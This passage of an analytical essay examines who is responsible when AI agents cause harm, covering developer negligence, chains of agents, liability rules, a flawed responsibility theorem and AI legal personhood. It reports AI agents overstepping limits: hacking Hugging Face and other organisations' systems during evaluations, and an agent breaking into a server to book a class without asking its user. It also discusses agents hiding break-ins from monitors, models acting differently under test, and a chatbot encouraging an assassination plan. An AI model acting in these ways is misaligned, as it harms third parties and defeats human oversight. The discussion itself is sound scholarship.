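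Nobody could have predicted this particular tip, but anyone who gives an agent access to random websites should expect it to fill in a form eventually. Anthropic could have forbidden it to submit forms or given it copies of the pages, and neither precaution requires understanding how the model works. Anthropic also had reason to look for such problems earlier, because in July it had reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

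Such incidents are now common enough that no leading developer can call the next one a complete surprise. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). Some come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused any harm, so the number is better evidence of what developers know than of how much damage AI has done.

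### Is it wrong to build a machine that nobody can control?

OpenAI and Anthropic could have checked and stopped their agents, so ordinary negligence is enough to explain what they did wrong. A superintelligence might deceive every monitor and prevent anyone from switching it off. Once it was running, its makers could do nothing to prevent harm, so any fault would have to lie in the decision to build it. The argument that they would be at fault goes as follows:

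1. It is wrong to put other people in grave danger without their consent, unless there is a strong enough justification.
2. Developers who build a very powerful machine that they cannot control put other people in grave danger.
3. The developers know this.
4. So they are at fault, unless they have a strong enough justification.

This resembles tracing, but here the developers are at fault even if nothing goes wrong, just as a drunk driver is at fault even if he hits nobody.

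The second premise is true only if people cannot control the machine. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build systems that people can control, and they may succeed, but they have to decide whether to go ahead before they know if they will. A developer with strong evidence that its system can be controlled is in a different position from one that only hopes to find a method in time.

Statements from people inside the companies support the third premise. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. OpenAI wrote in August that the abilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he considers current models low-risk. He gave it two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so it does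 not show what OpenAI knew in July. But the estimate makes it hard for Anthropic to claim later that nobody there had considered a catastrophe. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, complains that companies are rushing ahead although nobody has a clear plan for dealing with the risks.

#### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Developers can reply that advanced AI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and that every useful technology carries some risk. A surgeon may rightly perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient would otherwise die. But the surgeon's patient agrees to the operation and is the one who benefits. Most people have not agreed to let AI companies risk their lives, and many have little say in whether the companies do so.

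The possible benefits would also have to be enormous. A 10% chance that 8.3 billion people die amounts to 830 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide in 14 years. Besides building superintelligence now or never building it, the companies could build it later, after more work on safety.

Suppose superintelligence would save 20 million lives a year, and that waiting five years would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. The delay would lead to 100 million more deaths but prevent 415 million expected deaths from extinction. If waiting lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, it would prevent about 42 million expected deaths, fewer than the delay would cause. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Nobody knows how much safer a delay would make superintelligence, but a company that says the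 benefits justify the risk should be able to explain why it expects waiting to reduce the risk so little.

The benefits justify some activities better than others. OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability to find out what safeguards they needed, and it expects other companies' models to have similar abilities soon. That is a good reason to run such tests, but not to run them without monitoring.

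#### Would a rival build it anyway?

Developers also argue that if they stopped, a less careful company would build the same machine. In its simple form, this is a poor excuse. A factory owner who poisons a river cannot defend himself by saying that another factory would have poisoned it. Every company in a race can make the same argument about the others, so accepting it would excuse all of them for a disaster that any of them might have preferred to avoid.

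A more careful version of the argument is that the company makes the outcome safer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 12% if a reckless company builds superhuman AI first and 10% if a careful one does. The careful company then lowers the risk by taking part, provided that it wins and that its participation does not make everyone hurry. If the extra competition raises both risks by three percentage points, the risk is 13% even if the careful company wins, compared with 12% if it had stayed out.

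This defence depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, so each lapse weakens it. It also requires the company to support rules that would slow everyone down, since these would remove the need to race. A company that opposed them could not keep blaming its competitors for the pace of development.

OpenAI's response to the break-in is some evidence that a leading company can slow down. It paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned such training run was still on hold. Pausing is much easier than giving up superintelligence, and OpenAI did it only after a public embarrassment. But it used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its rivals had not prevented it from doing either before July.

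## Can responsibility be divided among many people and many AI agents?

OpenAI was the only company to blame for the Hugging Face break-in. More often, several companies and many people contribute to a harm. A court can divide the cost among them by a rule because the cost is a fixed sum, but blame is harder to divide. Two people can both be fully to blame for one death. When a hundred people each do very little, it can seem that nobody deserves much blame.

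### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Companies have the same problem.

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. One patient takes 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, every day. The pharmacy's agent asks a second agent for her dose, and the second asks a third to look it up in her old clinic's records. The records list her weekly total, 35 mg, but somewhere along the way the words "per week" disappear. She follows the new label, which lists 35 mg a day, and nearly bleeds to death.

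A different company built each agent. An engineer at one company left the unit out of a data format. A tester at another assumed that all doses were daily. A manager at the pharmacy had ended pharmacist checks of renewals to save time. Each can truthfully say that the patient would have been fine if one of the others had been more careful.

According to Thompson, people usually respond to such cases by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming the whole group, and both responses distort what responsibility means. The pharmacy's chief executive may never have heard of the data format, and the group may include someone who warned against dropping the check. Thompson would judge each person by what they caused and what they chose. By that standard the manager bears the most responsibility, because she removed the step meant to catch such mistakes.

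She cannot reduce her blame by pointing to the engineer. If two people separately put a lethal dose of poison in a man's tea, each is fully responsible for his murder. If it takes both doses to kill him, it is more debatable whether each is less responsible.

When we judge people one by one, we don't always find someone who deserves serious blame. If the pharmacy had kept the check and a tired pharmacist had missed the error, three ordinary slips would have produced a near-fatal overdose. People might then blame the pharmacist simply because she was the last human in the chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

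### When nobody recorded who instructed whom

Anita Srinivasan discusses chains like the pharmacy's in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. No person chose that combination, because the first agent picked its helpers while it was working. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that this law does not help a court choose among the three companies.

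In the warfarin case, responsibility depends heavily on which agent dropped the words "per week". If the third agent sent "35 mg per week" and the second passed on "35 mg", the second agent made the error. If the third agent sent only "35 mg", the error began with the third agent. Without the messages, nobody can tell which happened.

Such records are often incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records one agent calling an outside service but not which agent gave it the task. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. If they can recover it for 700 of 1,000 actions, the score is 0.7, but the harmful action may be among the other 300.

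Responsibility is harder to assign when different companies hold the information. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that finding the root cause is difficult when each company has only part of the evidence. Using many agents adds to the difficulty. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task spread over thousands of subagents, whose decisions no human can easily reconstruct afterward.

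Here somebody may well be at fault but escape blame because nobody can prove it, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is at fault even when all the facts are known. Better records would help, and Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, since even a perfect log is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it describes.

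Even a complete log may show no mistake by any single agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some behaviour emerges only when agents interact. The third agent's manual might state clearly that it reports weekly totals, and the second agent's manual might state just as clearly that it expects daily doses. Both agents then worked as described, and the fault lies in connecting them without checking that they were compatible. If an agent connected them, we then have to ask who allowed it to do so unchecked.

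### Five layers of human choices

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) offers a way to organise that search. It argues that every machine learning system begins with an objective that a person chose, and that people make further choices at each later stage. It sorts these choices into five layers. The table applies these layers to the pharmacy's own agent, with some invented details.

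| Layer | Who usually decides | Choice in the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and the developer | The developer rewards the agent for completing renewals quickly |
| Training | The developer | The training examples include few weekly doses |
| Deployment | The deployer | The pharmacy drops the pharmacist's check and sets no maximum dose |
| Use | The user | The patient asks for her usual prescription |
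| Later care | Users and operators | The pharmacy ignores a complaint about another wrong label |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice was the party's own, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility the party therefore bears. The patient did nothing wrong. The pharmacy bears the most responsibility because it knew the drug was dangerous, had received a warning, and could have caught a sevenfold error by setting a maximum dose. The developer is also at fault if it knew that its agent confused units and neither corrected the problem nor told the pharmacy.

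Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses how to weight the die, though not how a particular roll comes out, so it has to answer for the risks it built in. The comparison is a good reply to a developer who says nobody could have predicted a particular sentence.

Hilbert's emphasis on intention is less convincing. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny that you intend the means you use to reach your goal. But a developer that gives a model a goal often leaves the means to the model. OpenAI wanted to know how well its agents could hack, but it did not choose an attack on Hugging Face as a way to find out, so its fault was carelessness rather than intention. Most of Hilbert's framework depends on his second question, about foreseeable harm, which is close to the question courts already ask about negligence.

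The layers also fit a single system better than a chain of systems. In the warfarin case, each of the three agents has its own objective, training and deployment, and the framework has no rule a court could use to weigh company Z's training against company Y's deployment. Hilbert lists this as a gap that needs clearer legal precedents. His framework is a proposal, not existing law. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

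The framework is useful in cases like the 2023 lawsuit in which families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that the families allege the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm served only as a guide.

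In Hilbert's terms, the two sides disagree about deployment (whether staff really treated the algorithm as a guide) and later care (what the company did when it learned of errors). Internal instructions to staff would be good evidence about deployment, and records of overturned denials about later care. The 90% figure probably overstates the error rate if it counts only denials that patients appealed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

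### Making one company pay for everyone

When several parties cause a harm that nobody can separate into parts, Hilbert points to joint and several liability. Under this rule, each liable party owes the victim the whole amount. The victim can collect it from any of them but cannot collect it twice, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose the overdose costs the patient $1 million, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the pharmacy, 30% to company Y and 20% to company Z. Company Y is bankrupt.

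| | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Patient receives | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Patient can collect from the pharmacy | $500,000 | up to $1,000,000 |
| Who bears company Y's missing $300,000 | The patient | The pharmacy and company Z |

The rule can be harsh on company Z, which might have to pay the full million if the pharmacy also went bankrupt. The argument for it is that somebody has to bear the missing $300,000, and the patient is the only one who did nothing wrong. Having to pay the full amount does not imply that company Z deserves all the blame.

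Hilbert's model for AI supply chains is Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* explains that one party can sometimes face the entire cleanup bill when the harm is indivisible. Hilbert adds that a polluter that wants to pay less must prove its share is smaller. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to keep the logs Srinivasan wants, because without them a company could not show that another company's agent made the error.

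Joint and several liability still requires the victim to show that each defendant is liable for something. A patient who does not know which agents handled her prescription may not know whom to sue. It would help if the law presumed, as Srinivasan suggests, that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise.

### A theorem about dividing responsibility

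In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue that better rules and records cannot always solve the problem. They claim to prove that when AI agents are autonomous enough and work in a loop with people, no division of responsibility can satisfy four reasonable requirements.

In their notation, ρᵢ is the share of responsibility assigned to person or agent i. CEᵢ, the causal effect of i's action, is how much that action changes the probability of the outcome. κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what i does and knows, which serves as a measure of foresight.

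| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those who affected the outcome bear responsibility | If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds their foresight | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share reaches a minimum size, τ | ρᵢ ≥ τ > 0 for some i |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σρᵢ = 1 |

The paper measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. An agent that scores about 0.9 on both has an autonomy of about 0.8. A loop's autonomy is that of its least autonomous AI agent.

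Consider a doctor and two AI agents. One agent suggests a diagnosis, the other recommends a treatment, and the doctor's response goes back to the first agent, which revises its diagnosis. Suppose the least autonomous agent scores 0.8 and the patient suffers a harm that only these three could affect. The proof then goes as follows:

1. By attributability, only the doctor and the two agents can have a share.
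2. A lemma, or preliminary result, states that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy score. Here that is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
3. By the foreseeability bound, each share is therefore at most 0.2.
4. The three shares add up to at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.
5. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, so at least 0.4 of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

In a loop of n members, the members' shares can add up to 1 only if n × (1 − autonomy) is at least 1. So autonomy can be at most 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for three members. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. The theorem does not cover chains in which people review the AI's work but their responses do not go back to it.

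The arithmetic is correct, but law and ordinary morality don't apply the foreseeability bound. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on his way home, and he does. The bound would limit his share of the responsibility to 0.0001 and assign the other 0.9999 to nobody. Courts ask whether he should have foreseen that kind of harm. If so, he can be liable for all of it, however unlikely it was.

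The driver's case violates the four requirements even though it involves no AI and no loop. It also undermines a second claim by Tibebu and Shemtaga, that a legitimate division always exists below the horizon. Their argument assumes that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1, but if three people each foresee a rare accident with a probability of 1%, the total is only 0.03.

Completeness is doubtful too. Under joint and several liability, three defendants can each be liable for the whole $1 million, so their liabilities add up to $3 million even though the patient collects only $1 million. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of completeness because it ensures that someone has to pay for every harm. But it does so by letting liabilities overlap, and the shares they propose cannot overlap. Blame can also overlap, as it does for the two poisoners.

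#### The gap in the proof

The theorem fails even for someone who accepts all four requirements, because the lemma in step 2 is wrong. The appendix to the paper starts from a different limit on foresight:

κᵢ ≤ P + √(I/2)

P is how often the outcome happens anyway (its base rate), and I measures how much information i has about the outcome. Autonomous agents are hard to understand, so they can make I small, but not P. The appendix then drops P without justification when it moves to the limit of 1 minus autonomy.

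Suppose the treatment causes nausea in 90% of patients. A doctor who doesn't know what the two agents are doing can still predict nausea with a probability of 0.9, but under the lemma her foresight would be at most 0.2. If each of the three members had a foresight of 0.9, their shares could total up to 2.7, more than the 1 that completeness requires.

The lemma also contradicts itself. Every outcome is either "harm" or "no harm". Anyone outside the loop who cannot affect the chance of harm cannot affect the chance of no harm either, so the lemma applies to both. The doctor would then have to give each a probability of at most 0.2, for a total of at most 0.4, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

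Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the unassigned responsibility with the theorem's own formula, so the test could not have exposed a false lemma. They acknowledge that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency and are not evidence about real systems.

#### What survives

If a rule caps each person's share of responsibility and there are too few people to reach the total, some responsibility is left over, whether or not AI is involved. Oddly, adding two more doctors to the loop would remove the gap, because five shares of 0.2 add up to 1. Yet Thompson's problem is that more hands usually make it harder to find someone to blame.

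Tibebu and Shemtaga's point about loops is more useful. Suppose the first agent suggests pneumonia, the doctor orders tests for pneumonia, and the agent becomes more confident because she seems to agree. After a few rounds, the doctor and both agents are committed to a wrong diagnosis. No measurement can show that the doctor contributed 30% of the error and the agents 70%, because each was responding to the others. A court can still set shares by a rule or make one party pay the whole amount.

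Their practical advice is therefore still sound without the theorem. They suggest designing systems so that AI agents do not observe and adapt to a human reviewer's responses while a decision is still open. The doctor would then check a diagnosis that her own reactions had not shaped. If it turned out to be wrong, investigators could compare the agents' recommendation with her decision.

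## Could the AI system itself be at fault?

Tibebu and Shemtaga gave AI agents shares of responsibility alongside the doctor, which makes sense only if a machine can be responsible for something. Matthias assumed that we cannot fairly blame a machine, but said little about why.

IMDA's example of the agent that hacked into a server to book a class is a useful test of whether an AI system can be at fault. We would blame a human assistant who did the same. He would have a reason for breaking in, know it was wrong, be able to explain himself to his employer, and be capable of suffering if punished. Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions blame requires. Greater intelligence would enable a machine to meet some of them but not all.

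### What would greater intelligence supply?

Someone acts for a reason when they do something because they expect it to serve a goal. AI agents already behave this way. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) gave agents tasks with one obstacle after another. In fifty trials, no agent drifted from its goal, and some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code to get around obstacles. An AI system, Claude Code, designed and ran these experiments with little human direction and made the first evaluation of the results, so they are not strong evidence on their own. But they are consistent with what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A more intelligent agent would presumably be even better at choosing ways to reach its goals.

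It is harder to assess whether an AI system grasps moral reasons. The booking agent noted that it would normally check with its user first, so it could state the rule it was about to break. A superintelligence could probably predict what any judge would think of its plans, but it could do so without giving that judgment any weight in its decisions. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, that of psychopaths who can say that hurting people is wrong but seem unmoved by it. Some think this partly excuses them, while others think that knowing the rule is enough to make them blameworthy. Whether an AI system gives any weight to a moral rule depends on its training, and making it more intelligent does not guarantee that it will.

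Some philosophers also think that a being without feelings cannot understand why causing pain is wrong. This requirement may be too strict, because people born unable to feel physical pain still learn that they should not hit others, although they can draw on other kinds of distress.

An AI system can explain its actions when asked, but the explanation may be false. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) cites experiments in which language models gave plausible reasoning for answers that actually depended on how the researchers had framed the question. People invent reasons too, and a more intelligent machine might only invent better ones. It is also unclear which machine should answer for the harm. A company might run a thousand copies of the booking agent, delete the copy that broke in as soon as it finished, and replace the whole model a month later, whereas the human assistant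 would still be the same person.

Sparrow stressed the condition that the offender can be punished, and he thought punishment has to make the offender suffer. *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* adds that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel states like pride and shame. Intelligence may not bring such feelings, and List (2021) considers conscious AI still very hypothetical. However, we blame dead tyrants, whom nobody can punish. Sparrow could reply that a tyrant was able to suffer while alive. But then the requirement is about what kind of being the tyrant was, and we would need a further reason to think that only beings who can suffer can do wrong.

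### Comparing AI with dogs and companies

In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed a way to discuss the morality of machines without settling whether they have minds. On their view, a moral agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, acts with some independence, adapts its behaviour, and can do good or evil. A rescue dog that finds a buried skier is a moral agent in this sense. The dog is *accountable* for the rescue, meaning that it is the source of something good, but it is not *responsible*, because responsibility requires the right mental states.

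This view is useful in practice because if an AI agent keeps breaking into servers, engineers can judge its behaviour to be bad, then correct, disconnect or delete it, without first needing a theory of consciousness. But a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense need not be at fault for anything. A computer virus that adapts could also qualify, and nobody thinks a virus is at fault for what it does. Their view is therefore compatible with Matthias's claim that we cannot fairly blame the machine.

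The philosopher Christian List goes further by comparing AI systems with companies. He argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, beyond the responsibility of their members.

A company's decision can differ from what most of its members think. For example, three managers are deciding whether to recall a heater, and company policy requires a recall if a defect is both dangerous and common. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is dangerous but rare, and Carla thinks it is common but harmless. If they vote on each question separately, two of them find the defect dangerous and two find it common, so the company recalls the heater even though Ben and Carla see no need to.

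A company has no feelings of its own, yet we often blame companies, and courts convict them. List thinks that if a company can be at fault without feelings, an AI system might be too, provided it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgement.

The main objection is that a company is made up of people. When a court fines the heater company, its managers may feel ashamed, its shareholders lose money, and somebody rewrites the policy. An AI system contains nobody who could react in these ways. List can answer that the system doesn't need to feel shame as long as it corrects itself. But developers would need to know that it was really responding to moral reasons, and tests may not show this because current models may behave differently when they recognise one.

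List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to act morally, or if someone has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first requirement is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take on liability fills a gap only if there is a separate reason to hold whoever accepts it responsible. Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" has the same weakness, since agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy.

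### Can a system that maximises a score follow a norm?

Sarma argues that today's language models cannot be responsible, however intelligent they become. The argument starts from a common training method in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from those rankings to give each answer a single score, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

According to Sarma, following norms requires two abilities that this method rules out. The first is treating some limits as absolute. If an accurate answer earns 100 points and a false one that pleases the user earns 101, a system that maximises points will give the false one. The second is stopping when about to cross a limit. A pilot stops relying on instruments that contradict each other, whereas an autopilot keeps calculating from the bad data. On Sarma's account, a model that refuses a request has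 not stopped in this sense, because the refusal was merely the output with the highest score.

Some evidence supports this. Users can often get a model to do something it normally refuses by rewording the request, as one would expect if its refusals were strong preferences rather than absolute limits. Models trained this way also tend to agree with users who are wrong.

The argument is seriously flawed because it treats the goal of training as the goal of the trained system. When a model answers a question, it normally calculates which words are likely to come next, not how many points each answer would earn. Training on a single score could in principle produce a system with firm limits. Evolution also selected human brains by something close to a single score, reproductive success, yet people keep promises that don't help them reproduce.

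Sarma replies that maximising a score fully determines what an AI system does but not what a person does, but that is the point in dispute. People also give up their principles under enough pressure. An accountant who would never falsify the books for $1,000 might do it for $1 million, and we would blame her. Sarma says people who give in still have the ability to hold firm and have failed to use it. We would need a reason not to say the same of a model that refuses a thousand harmful requests and grants one.

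Sarma also concludes that the responsibility gap is a "mirage", because if a machine cannot bear responsibility, all of it stays with people. This does not follow, since Matthias derived the gap partly from the premise that we cannot blame the machine. To close the gap, Sarma would have to show that some person could have controlled and foreseen the harm.

### Why crimes require a guilty mind

A criminal conviction condemns a person as well as punishing them, so courts usually require both a guilty mind and a forbidden act. In 1952 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Joseph Morissette, who had taken old bomb casings from an air force practice range and sold them for scrap. He said he thought the air force had abandoned them, which would mean he took government property without intending to steal it.

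Courts cannot observe a defendant's intention directly, so they infer it from what the person did. A court that did the same for the booking agent would find a good deal of evidence of intention, because the agent met an obstacle, found a way around it, considered asking permission and decided not to. Gervais and Nay nevertheless oppose attributing guilt to AI systems, because punishment assumes an offender whom others can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way. Krook (2026) adds in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that under current law an AI system is not a legal person, has no legal capacity to act, and has no mind that could be guilty.

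In Britain in December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise", and later assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

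Krook thinks a person who had sent those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Under English law, very little encouragement is enough. In a 1997 case, the court said that a man who answers "oh goody" when someone offers to kill his wife has given enough encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime. A companion chatbot designed to be agreeable might have praised a harmless plan in much the same words, so its replies are weak evidence that it intended anything.

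Krook also describes how an AI agent could commit a physical crime without any human having a guilty mind. A user gives the agent a lawful goal, and the agent decides that burglary is the quickest way to achieve it. It hires one person online to photograph a door, another to collect a key and a third to carry away a box. Each thinks the job is innocent. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people, though its listings seem harmless. In February 2026, for example, one agent sought someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

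Sometimes a person had a guilty mind before the AI system acted. A person is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway, even if they do not foresee exactly what will happen. Gervais and Nay argue that companies could be reckless when they release a powerful agent in a field such as finance or healthcare without adequate safeguards. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a company could not escape blame by deliberately avoiding tests that might reveal the danger. As researchers publish more about what agents do, it becomes harder for a company to claim that it did not know of the danger.

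#### Deterring machines instead of blaming them

A company that took every reasonable precaution was not reckless. The legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor use the term "Hard AI Crime" for cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no human is responsible. They propose that in such cases the law should aim to deter the machine rather than find someone who deserves punishment.

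Economists who study crime assume that an offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for booking the class by breaking in, and its developers detect one in five break-ins. The penalty must exceed 50 points to deter it, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. This model may fit some AI agents better than it fits people, who often commit crimes while drunk or angry, without calculating. It also applies to any system that responds to penalties, even one without a guilty mind.

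Deterrence gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. If it learns to hide its break-ins so well that developers catch only one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 points. Penalising only detected break-ins also gives the agent a reason to get better at hiding them. A training penalty exists only because developers put it there, so the law would still have to deal with the developers, for example by requiring them to include one.

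### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay want courts to take an AI system's apparent intentions seriously without treating the system as a person. They call such a system a phantom agent because its actions have legal effects even though it has no legal standing of its own.

They argue that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also attribute intentions to companies. They say a court could similarly treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for one purpose, such as deciding a claim for damages, and then attribute that conduct to the people behind the AI rather than to the AI itself.

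They propose five factors for deciding when to do this. The table applies them to the booking agent.

| Factor | What a court would ask | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Did the system choose its own means? | Yes. The user asked only for a place in a class |
| Goal persistence | Did it keep going when it met obstacles? | Yes. It carried on after finding the server down |
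| Inducement of reliance | Did its makers design it to win people's trust? | It depends how the company presented it |
| Opacity | Is it hard to explain or reconstruct what it did? | Only partly, because it recorded its reasoning |
| Deployment context | Was the setting high-risk, or were the users vulnerable? | Booking a class is low-risk, but personal data was within reach |

A company that gives an agent more freedom would usually take on more of the risk. If a firm tells a salesman to get the best deal he can, it generally cannot refuse the contract he negotiates because it dislikes his tactics. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to a firm that gives an AI agent a similarly broad instruction, so the firm could not use the machine's independence as an excuse.

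A law firm's commentary on Mondaq points out that the five factors are not an established legal test. They also do not all concern intention. We cannot tell whether a system meant to do something from the fact that nobody can explain what it did. This opacity is a better reason to make the company prove that it was careful. The proposal also risks overstating human fault. If an agent lies during a negotiation and a court attributes the lie to its user, the user may appear to have committed fraud when she was at most careless. Gervais and Nay partly avoid this by allowing the same conduct to count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

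Their approach also works only if a court can attribute the conduct to a person or company, so it would not help with an AI system that has no owner.

### Would it help to make an AI system a legal person?

Legal personhood does not require a mind. Companies have it, and so does the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Brensing argues that AI systems should have limited legal personhood for practical reasons, whether or not they are conscious or deserve moral concern.

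Brensing proposes using two companies. An AI system would run the operating company, which could own property, sign contracts and answer claims in court. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and could veto its decisions or shut it down. The legal person would be the operating company, not the AI system. Brensing is developing a trial version in Cyprus. Gervais and Nay report that several US states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

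The best argument for this arrangement is that a victim would know whom to sue. The warfarin patient had to work out which of several companies' agents had dropped the words "per week". If each agent had its own company with its own assets, she would still need the records to work that out, but she could identify the company behind each agent.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) took the opposite view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI experts on October 30. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. People who suffer harm would have to confront "a faceless entity", in the English version quoted by Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. For example, the families of UnitedHealth's patients would not want to be told that their dispute was with the algorithm.

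Pope Leo XIV also argues, in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, that AI systems cannot be responsible because they have no moral conscience and do not know "from within" what responsibility means. He may be right, but the same text describes their internal representations as still unknown, which is a reason to be less certain about what they lack. His warning about personhood does not depend on this claim, because even a conscious machine could be a convenient scapegoat for the company that built it.

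Legal personhood for an AI system would obscure human responsibility only if it replaced human liability instead of adding to it. Companies are legal persons too, and suing one is often easier than finding the employee who made the mistake. When the European Parliament considered a status of "electronic persons" for robots in 2017, critics feared that it would replace human liability, and the idea failed partly for this reason.

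Brensing says his version differs because the holding company would remain liable, and because courts can reach people who set up a company to escape their obligations. But if the holding company always pays, the victim gains little from also being able to sue the operating company. If it does not always pay, she has to persuade a court to look behind two companies instead of one. Under Brensing's proposal, the operating company would also spend half of its net profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, partly to promote the recognition of artificial entities. The other half would go toward stability and expanding its capabilities, so none of the profits are reserved for victims.

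Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument" because it brings many rights and duties at once. Some scholars reply that legislators can choose which ones to include, and could allow people to sue an AI system without allowing it to vote or claim free speech. But duties are difficult to create without any rights, because an AI system would have to own something to pay damages. A system that owns property can also use it to pursue its own goals.

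### What would blaming or fining a machine achieve?

According to the ancient Greek writer Pausanias, the people of Thasos put a statue on trial after it fell on a man and killed him, and then threw it into the sea. Punishing the statue did not make other statues safer, whereas retraining an AI model can change how every future copy behaves. But developers can retrain a model without finding it guilty.

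A fine achieves even less if the machine owns nothing. Suppose a court orders the booking agent to pay $500,000 to the people whose data it leaked. If it has no assets, they get nothing. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes, therefore say that an AI agent with legal personhood would need assets of its own that a court could seize. Somebody would have to decide how much it needs. If the company behind the agent gives it $20,000, the victims recover 4% of their loss unless they can also sue the company. If they can't, the company has less reason to prevent the next leak than if it had to pay in full.

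Losing $20,000 might not matter to the agent either. A fine deters people because they want to keep their money, but Kolt pointed out that an AI agent does not need money.

Deleting the agent would stop it if people could find every copy. Gervais and Nay warn that AI systems can change form and reappear as other versions, which makes later punishment ineffective. Deletion can still protect the public, but as with destroying a dangerous dog, nobody has to decide first whether the agent deserves it.

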